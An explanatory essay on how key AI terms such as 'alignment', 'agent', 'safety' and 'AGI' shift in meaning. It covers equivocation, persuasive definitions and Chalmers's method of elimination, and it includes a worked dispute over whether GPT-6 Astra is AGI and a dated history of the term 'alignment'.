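# Shifting Meanings of Key Terms in AI Safety and Policy, and How to Manage Them

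## What it means for a word to shift, and why AI terms do

Semantic shift is a change over time in what a word means. "Girl" once meant a child of either sex, and its meaning narrowed over centuries with little harm. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), such changes can happen within a few years, while people are relying on the same words to write laws, fund research and judge products. "Alignment", "control", "capability", "race" and "safety" have several meanings each, and speakers rarely say which one they mean.

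*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives examples from its field. Some people use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from cyberattack, while others use it to mean what advanced AI implies for national security. "Alignment" may mean that a system fits the wishes of one user or that it fits the values of society. "Control" may refer to the whole problem of steering AI systems or to a particular set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most kinds of mental work). None of these uses is wrong, but an official who reads that a model is "aligned" and takes this to mean that it fits society's values may believe something the developer never tested.

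### Words, concepts and senses

Words are labels that people attach to concepts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* describes as the building blocks of thoughts. People can choose among several words for roughly the same concept. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes "artificial intelligence" as a practical alternative to "automata studies" and "complex information processing". One word can also express several concepts. "Bat", for example, can mean the animal or the club. Each distinct meaning that a word has in use is called a *sense*.

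A word can shift in more than one way. It may gain or lose a sense, or one of its senses may widen. Or its senses may stay the same while speakers go from mostly using one to mostly using another. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of the vocabulary in OpenAI's web articles and research publications, found what looks like a pure case of this last kind in the word "policy". In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is the rule by which the system picks its next action. Mentions of "policy" surged in 2017–2018, to 143 in the web articles and more than 200 in the publications, in phrases such as "policy gradient" and "train policy". In later years the company was writing about "usage policy" and "policy proposals". Both senses are older than OpenAI, so the change came from the company writing about other things, not from anyone redefining the word.

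"Safety" changed differently in the same texts. In 2019 it appeared in the name of Safety Gym, a platform of technical benchmarks. In 2023–2024 its use rose five-fold, and the new phrases were about risk, governance and committees. These uses are close enough to the technical one that a reader can miss the change, which hardly anyone would do with "policy". A count of phrases cannot show whether the word acquired a new sense or the company simply had more kinds of safety to discuss, so someone has to read the documents to find out.

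A word is *ambiguous* if it has several senses and *vague* if its borders are unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts "bat", which is ambiguous but not vague, with "is bald", which is vague but not ambiguous. Everybody agrees what baldness is, but some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. "Large" in "large language model" is vague in this way, because no particular size makes a model large. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A vague term needs a threshold, but a threshold does not help with an ambiguous term if half the readers think it measures something else, so somebody has to say which sense is meant.

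People also call a word ambiguous when it is only general. "Aunt" leaves open whether the woman is a mother's sister or a father's, but that doesn't give the word two meanings. "AI system" covers both a chess program and a chatbot in much the same way. A drafter who needs to distinguish them can add a detail without changing the definition.

AI terms are harder than "bat" because their senses are related. Linguists call this *polysemy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as ambiguity between closely connected meanings, but notes that many cognitive linguists see no principled line between the two. People rarely confuse the animal with the sports equipment, but a system that fits its user's wishes has much in common with one that fits society's values, and the same behaviour usually satisfies both descriptions.

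### Equivocation

Equivocation is the use of a word in two senses within one argument, so that the conclusion seems to follow when it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* has a familiar example, which goes roughly like this:

- Death is the end of life.
- The end of life is happiness.
- Therefore death is happiness.

"End" means "stopping" in the line about death and "purpose" in the line about happiness. If we replace the word with these two meanings, the premises say that death is the stopping of life and happiness is the purpose of life, and nothing follows about death and happiness. If we keep one sense throughout, the conclusion follows, but from a false premise, because happiness is not the stopping of life and death is not its purpose. The argument persuades, to the extent that it does, because a listener can accept each line in the sense that makes it true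 without checking whether the senses match.

The word "aligned" can shift in the same way. Suppose a company says that its model is aligned, that aligned AI acts on society's values, and that its model therefore acts on society's values. The company may have good evidence that the model does what its users ask, and it may be true by definition that AI aligned with society acts on society's values. But users sometimes ask for things that those values rule out, so the company's evidence does not establish its conclusion.

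Equivocation happens within a single argument. Two people have a verbal dispute when each uses a word consistently in their own sense and they disagree only because those senses differ. Both problems come from ambiguity, and an honest speaker can fall into either.

### Borrowed words and wishful mnemonics

AI terms shift partly because researchers took so many of them from ordinary talk about people. Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand* (1977) that AI had "borrowed freely from the vocabulary of psychology", and the name of the field was an example. Simon thought AI researchers used "thinking" and "understanding" more freely than experimental psychologists did, because behaviourism had left psychologists suspicious of mental vocabulary. When researchers give a borrowed word a technical meaning, it keeps its everyday one too.

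A year earlier, the computer scientist Drew McDermott had made the classic complaint about the practice. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) wrote as an insider about a field that had "always been on the border of respectability". One target was the *wishful mnemonic*. A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives a piece of a program as a reminder of what it is for. Programmers were using names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question", McDermott wrote in a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott thought such researchers might mislead many people, most of all themselves. He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

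"Begging the question" is used here in its strict sense of assuming what one has to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that works through a disputed key term. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether capital punishment is murder. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder assumes the disputed point by using that word. A program called UNDERSTAND has the same problem. Whether it understands anything is the research question, and giving it that name assumes the answer before there is any evidence. This is a different fault from equivocation, and renaming the program is a good test for it. If a claim about the program loses its force when the program is called G0034, the claim depended on the name.

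In a blog post that borrows McDermott's title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Paine (2009) notes that McDermott admitted to the mistakes his paper ridicules. Paine sums up wishful mnemonics as names for what one would like the program to do.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, extended the complaint to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. The RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation were among the most cited tests of language processing. When programs outscored people who took the same tests, typically workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk service, headlines announced that computers were getting better at reading than people. In Mitchell's view, the tests' names made that conclusion almost inevitable, although the tests covered only narrow versions of the skills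 and programs could sometimes score well by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions.

Mitchell considers the defence that such words are shorthand, and that engineers at IBM knew their Watson system did not read as people do, but answers that shorthand misleads the public and the press and can also shape how experts think about their own systems. The headlines are decent evidence that it misleads the press. Mitchell's quotations from experts are suggestive, such as a lead researcher on the Go-playing program AlphaGo saying that it "thought it would win", but they cannot show whether the speakers were confused or just using everyday language. Much of what Mitchell wrote in 2021 about the limits of AI is now out of date. This does not affect McDermott's argument, because a program's name is not evidence of understanding even if the program understands a great deal.

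### From specialists to everyone

Words also shift when a large community adopts the vocabulary of a small one, as with "agent". In reinforcement learning, robotics and decision theory, an agent is a system that selects actions in response to inputs from its environment. A thermostat nearly meets this definition. Economists use the word roughly to mean "actor". In everyday speech, an agent is someone who acts on intentions and can be held to account. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) traces the word's use in the press after Google promoted its "agentic" products at its 2025 I/O conference. One headline was about who is to blame when AI agents screw up, which fits the everyday sense of the word better than the technical one.

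The paper accepts the technical sense but objects to "semantic drift across registers", in which a word moves from one setting to another without its definition. Newcomers hear the word long before they see the definition, if they ever do, and assume it has the meaning they already know. "Agent" has probably also changed partly because the systems themselves now do far more without supervision than the textbook agents did, and a word's meaning may reasonably change along with the thing it names.

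### Speakers who gain

The history of the label "artificial intelligence" suggests that a term's meaning can shift because people benefit from using or avoiding it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* points out that the field's founding proposal aimed to secure funding and did not try to define intelligence. When enthusiasm and money dried up in the late 1980s, the label became a liability. Mitchell, who received a PhD in 1990, was advised to keep "artificial intelligence" off job applications, and people in machine learning (programs that build predictive models from data) were quick to say that they worked in a different discipline. After about 2010, machine learning began to produce striking results, and "AI" was suddenly everywhere. Similar research therefore fell outside the term in one decade and inside it in another, depending on the field's reputation. This is one participant's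 recollection and not a count of documents, but McDermott had warned in 1984 that if funding collapsed, everybody would hurriedly rename their projects.

A looser sense can also make a prediction easier to fulfill. In 2019 Elon Musk promised that within a year Tesla would have more than a million cars with "full self-driving". That promise is much easier to keep if the phrase can cover a car whose driver has to keep watching the road. Mitchell observes that forecasts of this kind failed "despite attempts to redefine" the phrase.

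*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* describes a more elaborate manoeuvre, in which a speaker uses a word that suggests its rich everyday meaning to investors, policymakers and the public. When an expert objects, the speaker retreats to the word's narrow technical meaning, which is easy to defend. "Alignment" can be used this way because in popular and policy discussion it evokes a moral harmony between machines and human values. The pattern is real, but it is weaker evidence of strategy than the paper's title implies. A speaker can benefit from an ambiguity without having planned it, and a researcher who used the technical sense all along, but was misread by reporters, could give the expert the same reply.

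Speakers can benefit from a word's tone as well as from the range of things it applies to. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described how in his 1938 *Mind* essay "Persuasive Definitions" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charles Leslie Stevenson*). A *persuasive definition* changes what a word applies to but keeps the approval or disapproval it expresses. In Stevenson's example, retold in *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* from the French research laboratory ICAR, two people are discussing a friend. One says the friend has no culture, citing a thin education, clumsy conversation and a lack of literary references. The other points to the friend's imagination, sensitivity and originality, and replies that this is a person of far deeper culture than most. They may agree on every fact about the friend, but the second speaker has redefined "culture" as imagination rather than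 learning while keeping the word's praise.

Stevenson allowed that people do this unconsciously as well as on purpose. Perhaps imagination does deserve the esteem that people give to learning, but the definition transfers that esteem without an argument for it. Many words used about AI are open to the same treatment, including "safe", "responsible" and "trustworthy". *AI Security Priorities* notes that "trustworthiness" may cover robustness, transparency or any number of ethical concerns. A vendor could define trustworthy AI as AI that copes well with unusual inputs, test only for that, and still benefit from all the word's favorable associations.

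### Changing a concept in the open

People can also change a word's meaning openly and for stated reasons, which philosophers call *conceptual engineering*. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) presents it as assessing the concepts we have, proposing better ones and trying to get the proposals adopted. A dictionary, by contrast, reports how people use a word. A poor fit with existing usage is an objection to a descriptive definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains, but a conceptual engineer can accept some misfit if the new concept serves its purpose better. Rudolf Carnap did this in what he called explication, the replacement of a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. Someone who finds a concept defective can live with it, abandon it, improve it or replace it. *What is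 Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (Chalmers, 2020) adds that one can also build a concept where none existed, and that either kind of work may use an old word or a new one. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) applies the method to "AI safety", looking for the concept that would explain the most and do the most to reduce harm.

Engineering comes late in the process, however, and many disputed words turn out not to need it. The first step is to test whether a dispute is about a word at all, using the method of elimination, which means barring the word and seeing what disagreement remains. If the word is part of the trouble, the next step is to trace how it acquired its senses, using dated documents rather than memory. The third is to judge whether the ambiguity misled anyone who had a decision to make. The last is to choose whether to fix, split or replace the term, and to write the definition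 down where people will have to apply it.

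## How to tell whether a dispute is about words or about facts

In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James describes an argument over whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks quickly round a tree while the squirrel clings to the trunk and keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. James replied that it depends on what people mean by "going round". The man does go round the squirrel if they mean that he passes from the north of it to the east, then to the south and the west, but not if they mean that he gets to its side and behind its back. James thought that once people make this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

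In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2011) defines a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. Many disputes are only partly verbal, because people mean different things by a word and also disagree about the facts. People can also seem to agree only because they use a word differently. This may be true of a committee that unanimously endorses "aligned AI", and it is easy to miss because nobody objects.

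The account also covers people who don't have private meanings. Suppose everyone in James's story uses "go round" to mean whatever English speakers mean by it, and English speakers mean only one thing. Then somebody is wrong about English, but Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal because they all agree about where the man and the squirrel went. Most newspaper readers who argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI) probably also mean whatever the experts mean by the term, but have different ideas of what that is.

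Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people involved and what they already agree on. Two people who disagree over "the man went round the squirrel" are having an ordinary factual dispute if one of them thinks the animal was a mouse. Likewise, "Has AGI arrived?" can be a verbal question for some people and a factual one for others. Classifying the dispute correctly matters because, as Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the natural response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over.

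### The method of elimination

It would be simplest to ask both parties for their definitions, but people are often bad at defining words they use perfectly well. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that does not need definitions:

1. Bar the disputed term, along with any words that both sides accept as synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary on which the parties still disagree.
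3. Ask whether settling that sentence would help settle the original dispute. Roughly, if they came to agree that the new sentence is true, would they then agree that the original is true? And if they agreed that it is false, would they agree that the original is false?
4. Read off the result. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

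If two people are arguing over whether Lee Harvey Oswald killed Kennedy and we bar the word "killed", they still disagree about who fired the rifle, and settling that would settle much of the rest. Chalmers gives the example of a dispute over whether Pluto is a planet. Two astronomers can agree on Pluto's size, its orbit and what else is out there, and once we bar "planet", it is hard to find anything for them to disagree about.

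The third step is needed because any two people disagree about something. The astronomers may also differ on how much to spend on space probes, but settling that wouldn't tell them whether Pluto is a planet. Chalmers also excludes disagreements that bear on the original only through the word, an exclusion that causes trouble later. "Astronomical terms should be used in the way that is most useful for science" is a real claim, and agreeing on it might end the argument about Pluto, but only by settling what "planet" should mean.

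The new sentence may contain another suspect word. Two people who stop using the term "free will" may find that they disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible in a world where prior causes determine everything. That disagreement looks substantive, but repeating the test on "morally responsible" would help confirm it. Similarly, people who bar "aligned" are likely to use "safe" instead, and then they need to bar that too. The method also works for someone writing alone, who can check whether each claim can be stated without its key term before anyone else reads the draft.

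### Subscripts, taboos and precizations

For disputes of the form "What is X?", Chalmers has a version of the test that he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. We bar the word "freedom", call the first ability freedom1 and the second freedom2, and check whether the two people still disagree about anything involving either. If one thinks that moral responsibility requires freedom2 and the other doesn't, they have a disagreement worth arguing about. But if they agree that freedom1 brings a weaker kind of responsibility, and that freedom2 would be more valuable if anyone had it, they were arguing about a label.

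The parties may still disagree about whether freedom1 or freedom2 is *really* freedom. Chalmers answers that this can only be a question about how some community uses the word or which concept people have in mind, which linguists or psychologists can investigate. Once the parties agree on what freedom1 and freedom2 are like, nothing else about freedom depends on the answer. This argument is convincing in a philosophy seminar but, as Chalmers acknowledges, less so for a word in a contract.

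Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, had recommended much the same thing in a 2008 blog post, "Taboo Your Words". The name comes from a party game in which players describe a word without saying it or obviously related words. If two people arguing about whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound stop using the word "sound", one will say that the air vibrates and the other that nobody hears anything, and both can accept both claims. Yudkowsky intends the advice as much for one's own thinking as for arguments with others, since a familiar word can make people feel they understand something they have never spelled out. But his advice has no equivalent of Chalmers's third step, so it gives less help in deciding whether the remaining disagreement is the one people started with.

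The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess took a different approach in the 1950s, keeping the disputed word and making the sentence around it more exact. One sentence is a *precization* of another if it rules out at least one reasonable reading of the original and adds no new ones. "AGI has arrived" might become "At least one AI system now outperforms people at most paid work", or "At least one AI system now has the mental abilities of a well-educated adult". These rival precizations work much like subscripts. They are useful for anyone who cannot ban a word, such as a lawyer working with an existing statute. They are worse for diagnosing a dispute if people keep using the word, because each side can pick the reading that suits it and keep the word's prestige. Elimination is probably best for finding out what people disagree about, and precization for writing down the result.

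### Where the test gives out

Chalmers offers the method as a rule of thumb. It can't be a mechanical procedure, because the user has to recognise whether the dispute over the *new* sentence is verbal. It works by taking people from cases they are unsure about to clear ones.

Barring the disputed word can also fail as a test when speakers have no other words for their disagreement. Imagine a language whose only moral term is "good". If we bar "good", its speakers can no longer state any moral disagreement, but it would be silly to conclude that they have none. English has more moral terms but sometimes has the same problem. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their results) disagree about whether an act was right. If we bar "right", they will switch to "ought". If we bar that too, they may have no way to state their disagreement, even though they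 still disagree and may agree on every non-moral fact about the act.

Chalmers calls these substantive disputes *bedrock* because no more basic disagreement explains them. Likely bedrock words include "ought", "exist" and "conscious". For example, two people could agree about everything a mouse's brain does and still disagree about whether the mouse has experiences. Others reject this example, including Daniel Dennett, who thought that once we know what a mind can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. So philosophers can also disagree about whether a word is bedrock.

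People can also call a term bedrock to avoid explaining what they mean. Chalmers thinks the claim is rarely justified. If two people agree on everything else about a vehicle but still argue about whether it is a car, nobody thinks they have found a deep truth about cars. Anyone who calls an AI term bedrock should at least have tried a couple of rounds of elimination first.

### When the word is worth arguing about

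David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that it is often a mistake to dismiss a dispute because it is about words. A test that separates disputes about words from disputes about facts can lead people to do this. Suppose that two sports commentators know the same things about Secretariat, a champion racehorse, but disagree about whether he was an athlete. According to Plunkett and Sundell, each is using the word to argue for how people ought to use it, a practice they call *metalinguistic negotiation*. The disagreement is real because the commentators can't both get their way, and it may be worth having because calling someone an athlete honours them.

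The stakes are higher with "torture". Officials may agree on exactly what interrogators did to a prisoner and still argue over whether to call it torture, because laws forbid torture and the public condemns it. Chalmers says much the same about "torture" and "terrorism". Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, he also speaks of an "ethics of terminology", and he thinks the argument over Pluto is best understood as a debate of that kind. So he largely agrees with Plunkett and Sundell that such disputes can matter.

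But the test doesn't pick out these negotiations. The parties must state their disagreement without using *or mentioning* the word, and that disagreement must bear on the original dispute in some way other than through the word. A negotiation over "torture" fails both requirements, so it gets the same result as the argument about the squirrel.

The remedy is to run the test twice. On the first pass, we bar people from using or mentioning the word, which brings out any disagreement about the facts or about right and wrong. On the second, we let them mention the word and ask whether it *should* apply to this case, for what purpose, and what would change if it did. If they answer differently and a duty, a payment or the public's reaction depends on the answer, they have something to negotiate. If nothing depends on it, they can stop. The second pass needs different evidence. If everyone already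 agrees on what happened in the interrogation, more facts about it won't help much, but facts about what courts and voters do when they hear "torture" will. The answer may vary with the purpose, so the parties might settle on one use for the courtroom and another for a medical study.

### A worked case: has AGI arrived?

"Artificial general intelligence" was coined at least twice. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997 and hardly anyone noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, a future co-founder of DeepMind, proposed it as a book title. The book's contributors wanted a name for machines with broad abilities, because by then people were calling spam filters "artificial intelligence".

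The argument over whether AGI exists intensified on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Within days, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test.

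AGI has many definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. The AI researcher François Chollet emphasises how efficiently a system learns. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 DeepMind paper, sets no single threshold and, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google also separates the two, and argues that generality came first. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas early large language models were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have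 language" (*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*).

Suppose Dana says AGI has arrived, using Agüera y Arcas's sense of the term, and Lee says it hasn't, using the OpenAI charter's. Dana may well accept that no system yet outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and Lee may accept that language models have been attempting an open-ended range of tasks for years. If so, they agree that AGI exists in Dana's sense but not in Lee's. Their dispute is verbal, so no benchmark result could settle it.

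Dana and Lee could disagree forever about whether a system is AGI, even if they agree on all the facts about it. We should expect the same lasting controversy among experts if they are using several definitions. So it is a mistake to infer from experts' disagreement that AGI has not arrived, as 虎嗅网 does when it suggests that the controversy would end if a system had really crossed the line.

Now suppose instead that Dana thinks Astra meets the charter's definition too. When we bar "AGI", several disagreements survive.

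**Can Astra do most paid work better than people, with little supervision?** 吴 (2026) observes in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that the charter combines three conditions: a wide range of work, better performance than people, and a high degree of autonomy. Dana and Lee should take them separately. OpenAI's results, which AGI Society collects, are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains very hard mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to office routine. The answer also depends heavily on how reliable Astra must be. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra's independent working time falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. If Dana has been assuming the lower rate and Lee the higher one, they mean different things by "can do the work" and need another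 round of elimination.

These figures support Lee, at least for work that needs to be dependable. The same commentary describes a small shop in San Francisco, run by an AI alone, that fell behind on its rent and lost $62,000 in four months. This is only one case, and a person could have done as badly. A European Central Bank survey found that companies making heavy use of AI were more likely to add staff, but employment figures are less relevant here because companies can be slow to use what a system can already do.

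**Does Astra learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people?** Dana has much better evidence on this question. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Dana may quote the higher score and Lee the lower, but both are correct because each is using "Astra" to mean the model with a different harness.

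The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and said the key question was how robust the ability is. Open-ended tasks outside the games would help test that. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the whole internet first. ARC-AGI-3 can't test that objection, because it counts actions in a new environment, not the data used in training. Dana and Lee may agree that Astra picks up a new game quickly after reading far more than any person could.

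People in a dispute should also check that they are talking about the same system. Days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but weaker evidence of what Astra can do.

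**Does Astra remember what it learns?** This is where Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is most useful. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gave each a weight of 10%, so that 100% would mean AGI. These are the scores they published for two earlier OpenAI models:

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
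| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zeros for memory storage come from everyday tests, such as whether a system can recall the name of somebody it met yesterday. The scores are older than Astra, but anyone can grade these tests by hand, so Dana and Lee could run them on Astra themselves. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra invents its own notation in unfamiliar environments but then discards it and can't build on it in later tasks, which gives Lee some support. Dana could answer that a product can save notes and search them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they break down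 on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Dana and Lee can test that too, by giving Astra a job that lasts several weeks.

Even if Dana and Lee do all this and agree on every row of the table, they could still argue about the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the rows equally, because a system could gain nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. If Dana and Lee agree on that profile, their remaining dispute is about how to combine the scores.

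A high total would not settle their disagreement about paid work either, because Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI and not "economy-level AI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades rival families of AGI definitions, credits this kind with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can narrow the list to suit a favourite system. But it notes that such definitions leave out autonomous agency, one of the charter's three conditions.

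**Is Astra conscious?** Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to ask whether a system is conscious or has a soul, or else to mean superintelligence. If Lee's real objection is that Astra isn't conscious, elimination leads to "conscious," one of Chalmers's bedrock words, and none of the scores above would settle the dispute.

**Should people call it AGI?** On the second pass, Dana and Lee may use the word again. The contract with Microsoft no longer gives them a reason to care, but Musser writes that the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* makes the commercial interest plain in its title. Dana might argue that the word would make officials take Astra's abilities seriously. Lee might reply that officials would take it to mean "can do most people's jobs" and plan for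 the wrong thing. Evidence of how officials and investors understand the word would help settle this argument, but another benchmark wouldn't. Lee has the better case when the audience will assume the charter's sense, given the evidence about reliable work. The choice of word matters very little among specialists who have already agreed on a profile.

### An exchange that cleared away the word

In 2025 two sides of a larger argument tried something similar in public. The scenario *AI 2027* describes AI transforming the world within a few years, while the essay *AI as Normal Technology* expects gradual change like that brought by electricity and the internet. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), a group that included contributors to both works, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement. The list came out of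 a workshop where some of them had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

They noticed that "strong AGI" had caused "substantial confusion", so they defined it as AI systems that learn, adapt, generalise, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They then agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. The second point follows largely from the definition, since a system that adapts as well as the best people could move on to new tasks as fast as they can. It is still informative, because someone who had read only the titles might think that Kapoor and Narayanan denied that such a system would transform the world, when they actually doubt that anyone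 will build it soon.

The forecasts they agreed on could still be wrong. They all thought it possible that AI would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, and Astra reached 99.9% with its special harness in September 2026. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The Navier–Stokes proof already counts against that, unless mathematics doesn't count as science, which is another dispute the test could be applied to.

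Some disagreements remained after the stipulation. Kapoor and Narayanan think that strong AGI can't emerge from a laboratory alone, because building it will take real-world feedback, which will limit the pace. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The pace of research as AI takes over more of it will be evidence on this point.

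They also disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about real work. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, so comparing scores with performance in those jobs would test their view. The last disagreement is about safety. Both sides want ways to control AI systems that don't depend on solving alignment, but *AI 2027* expects such controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

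## Tracing a change of meaning in the history of "alignment"

People who took part in a debate are tempting witnesses to how its words changed, but they tend to remember the sense they used themselves. Dated texts are more reliable, and the work goes roughly like this:

1. Collect definitions from primary texts and date each one. Passing uses count too, because people don't always follow their own definitions.
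2. Separate the senses. Two definitions express different senses if some case fits one but not the other.
3. Note who used each sense and what they used it for, such as naming a research field, judging a product or deciding what to fund.
4. Check the dates, including the date of the particular sentence that the argument depends on.

"Alignment" is a good word to practise on because the people who gave it its different meanings have argued publicly about its history, and one of them had to correct a date.

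### An undated page

In February 2023 Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who had published a narrow definition of "AI alignment", disagreed about whether the term had started out broad. Wei Dai's main evidence came from the reference website Arbital, where Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, had defined the term as the research topic of developing advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano answered that he and others had been using the term more narrowly well before Yudkowsky wrote this.

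Arbital's broad definition of "alignment" was older than Christiano's usage, but it was easy to believe otherwise because Arbital showed no dates on its pages, and the Wayback Machine, which archives the web, had not captured this one until late 2017. Wei Dai had a screenshot of a January 2017 edit that already contained the broad definition, and Christiano then accepted that it came first.

A surviving copy of the page includes dates that readers of Arbital couldn't see. Yudkowsky created the page on 26 March 2015 and updated it on 27 January 2017. The sentence may be newer than the page, because Yudkowsky reworked the opening several times. Earlier versions attached the broad definition to "value alignment theory" and "AI alignment theory". It is safe to conclude that the present wording existed by January 2017 and that something close to it is older.

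Documents with a date can mislead in the same way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, released a research agenda in December 2014. The version that many people now read is Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It has a 2014 report number but cites papers from 2015, and MIRI announced its present title only in July 2016. In the 2014 text it was "necessary" to have a solid theoretical understanding of why one could be confident that an AI was aligned, but the later text changed this to "important". Quoting the later sentence as MIRI's position in 2014 therefore understates how strong that position was.

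Correcting the date of the Arbital page did not end the argument. Christiano granted that some people had used "alignment" broadly before 2017, but not that the word "clearly had a broader meaning". He pointed out that Yudkowsky's 2016 talk at Stanford sounded narrow. In it, Yudkowsky introduced alignment with a robot whose utility function (its score for how desirable each outcome is) doesn't match ours, then discussed how to give such agents the right goals. So Yudkowsky seems to have used the word in both senses within about two years. Finding out which sense was usual requires reading many texts, because dates only establish which text came first.

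### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

Yudkowsky earlier called the goal "Friendly AI". People at MIRI meant this to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct. But "friendly" made it sound as if the only task was to give the machine kind values, so they wanted a blander word.

In *Of Myths and Moonshine*, an essay published on the website Edge on 14 November 2014, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that researchers should stop pursuing pure intelligence and build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" (Russell, 2014). A machine may pursue exactly the goal its designers wrote down and still do terrible things, because they left out something people care about. Russell called this the value alignment problem.

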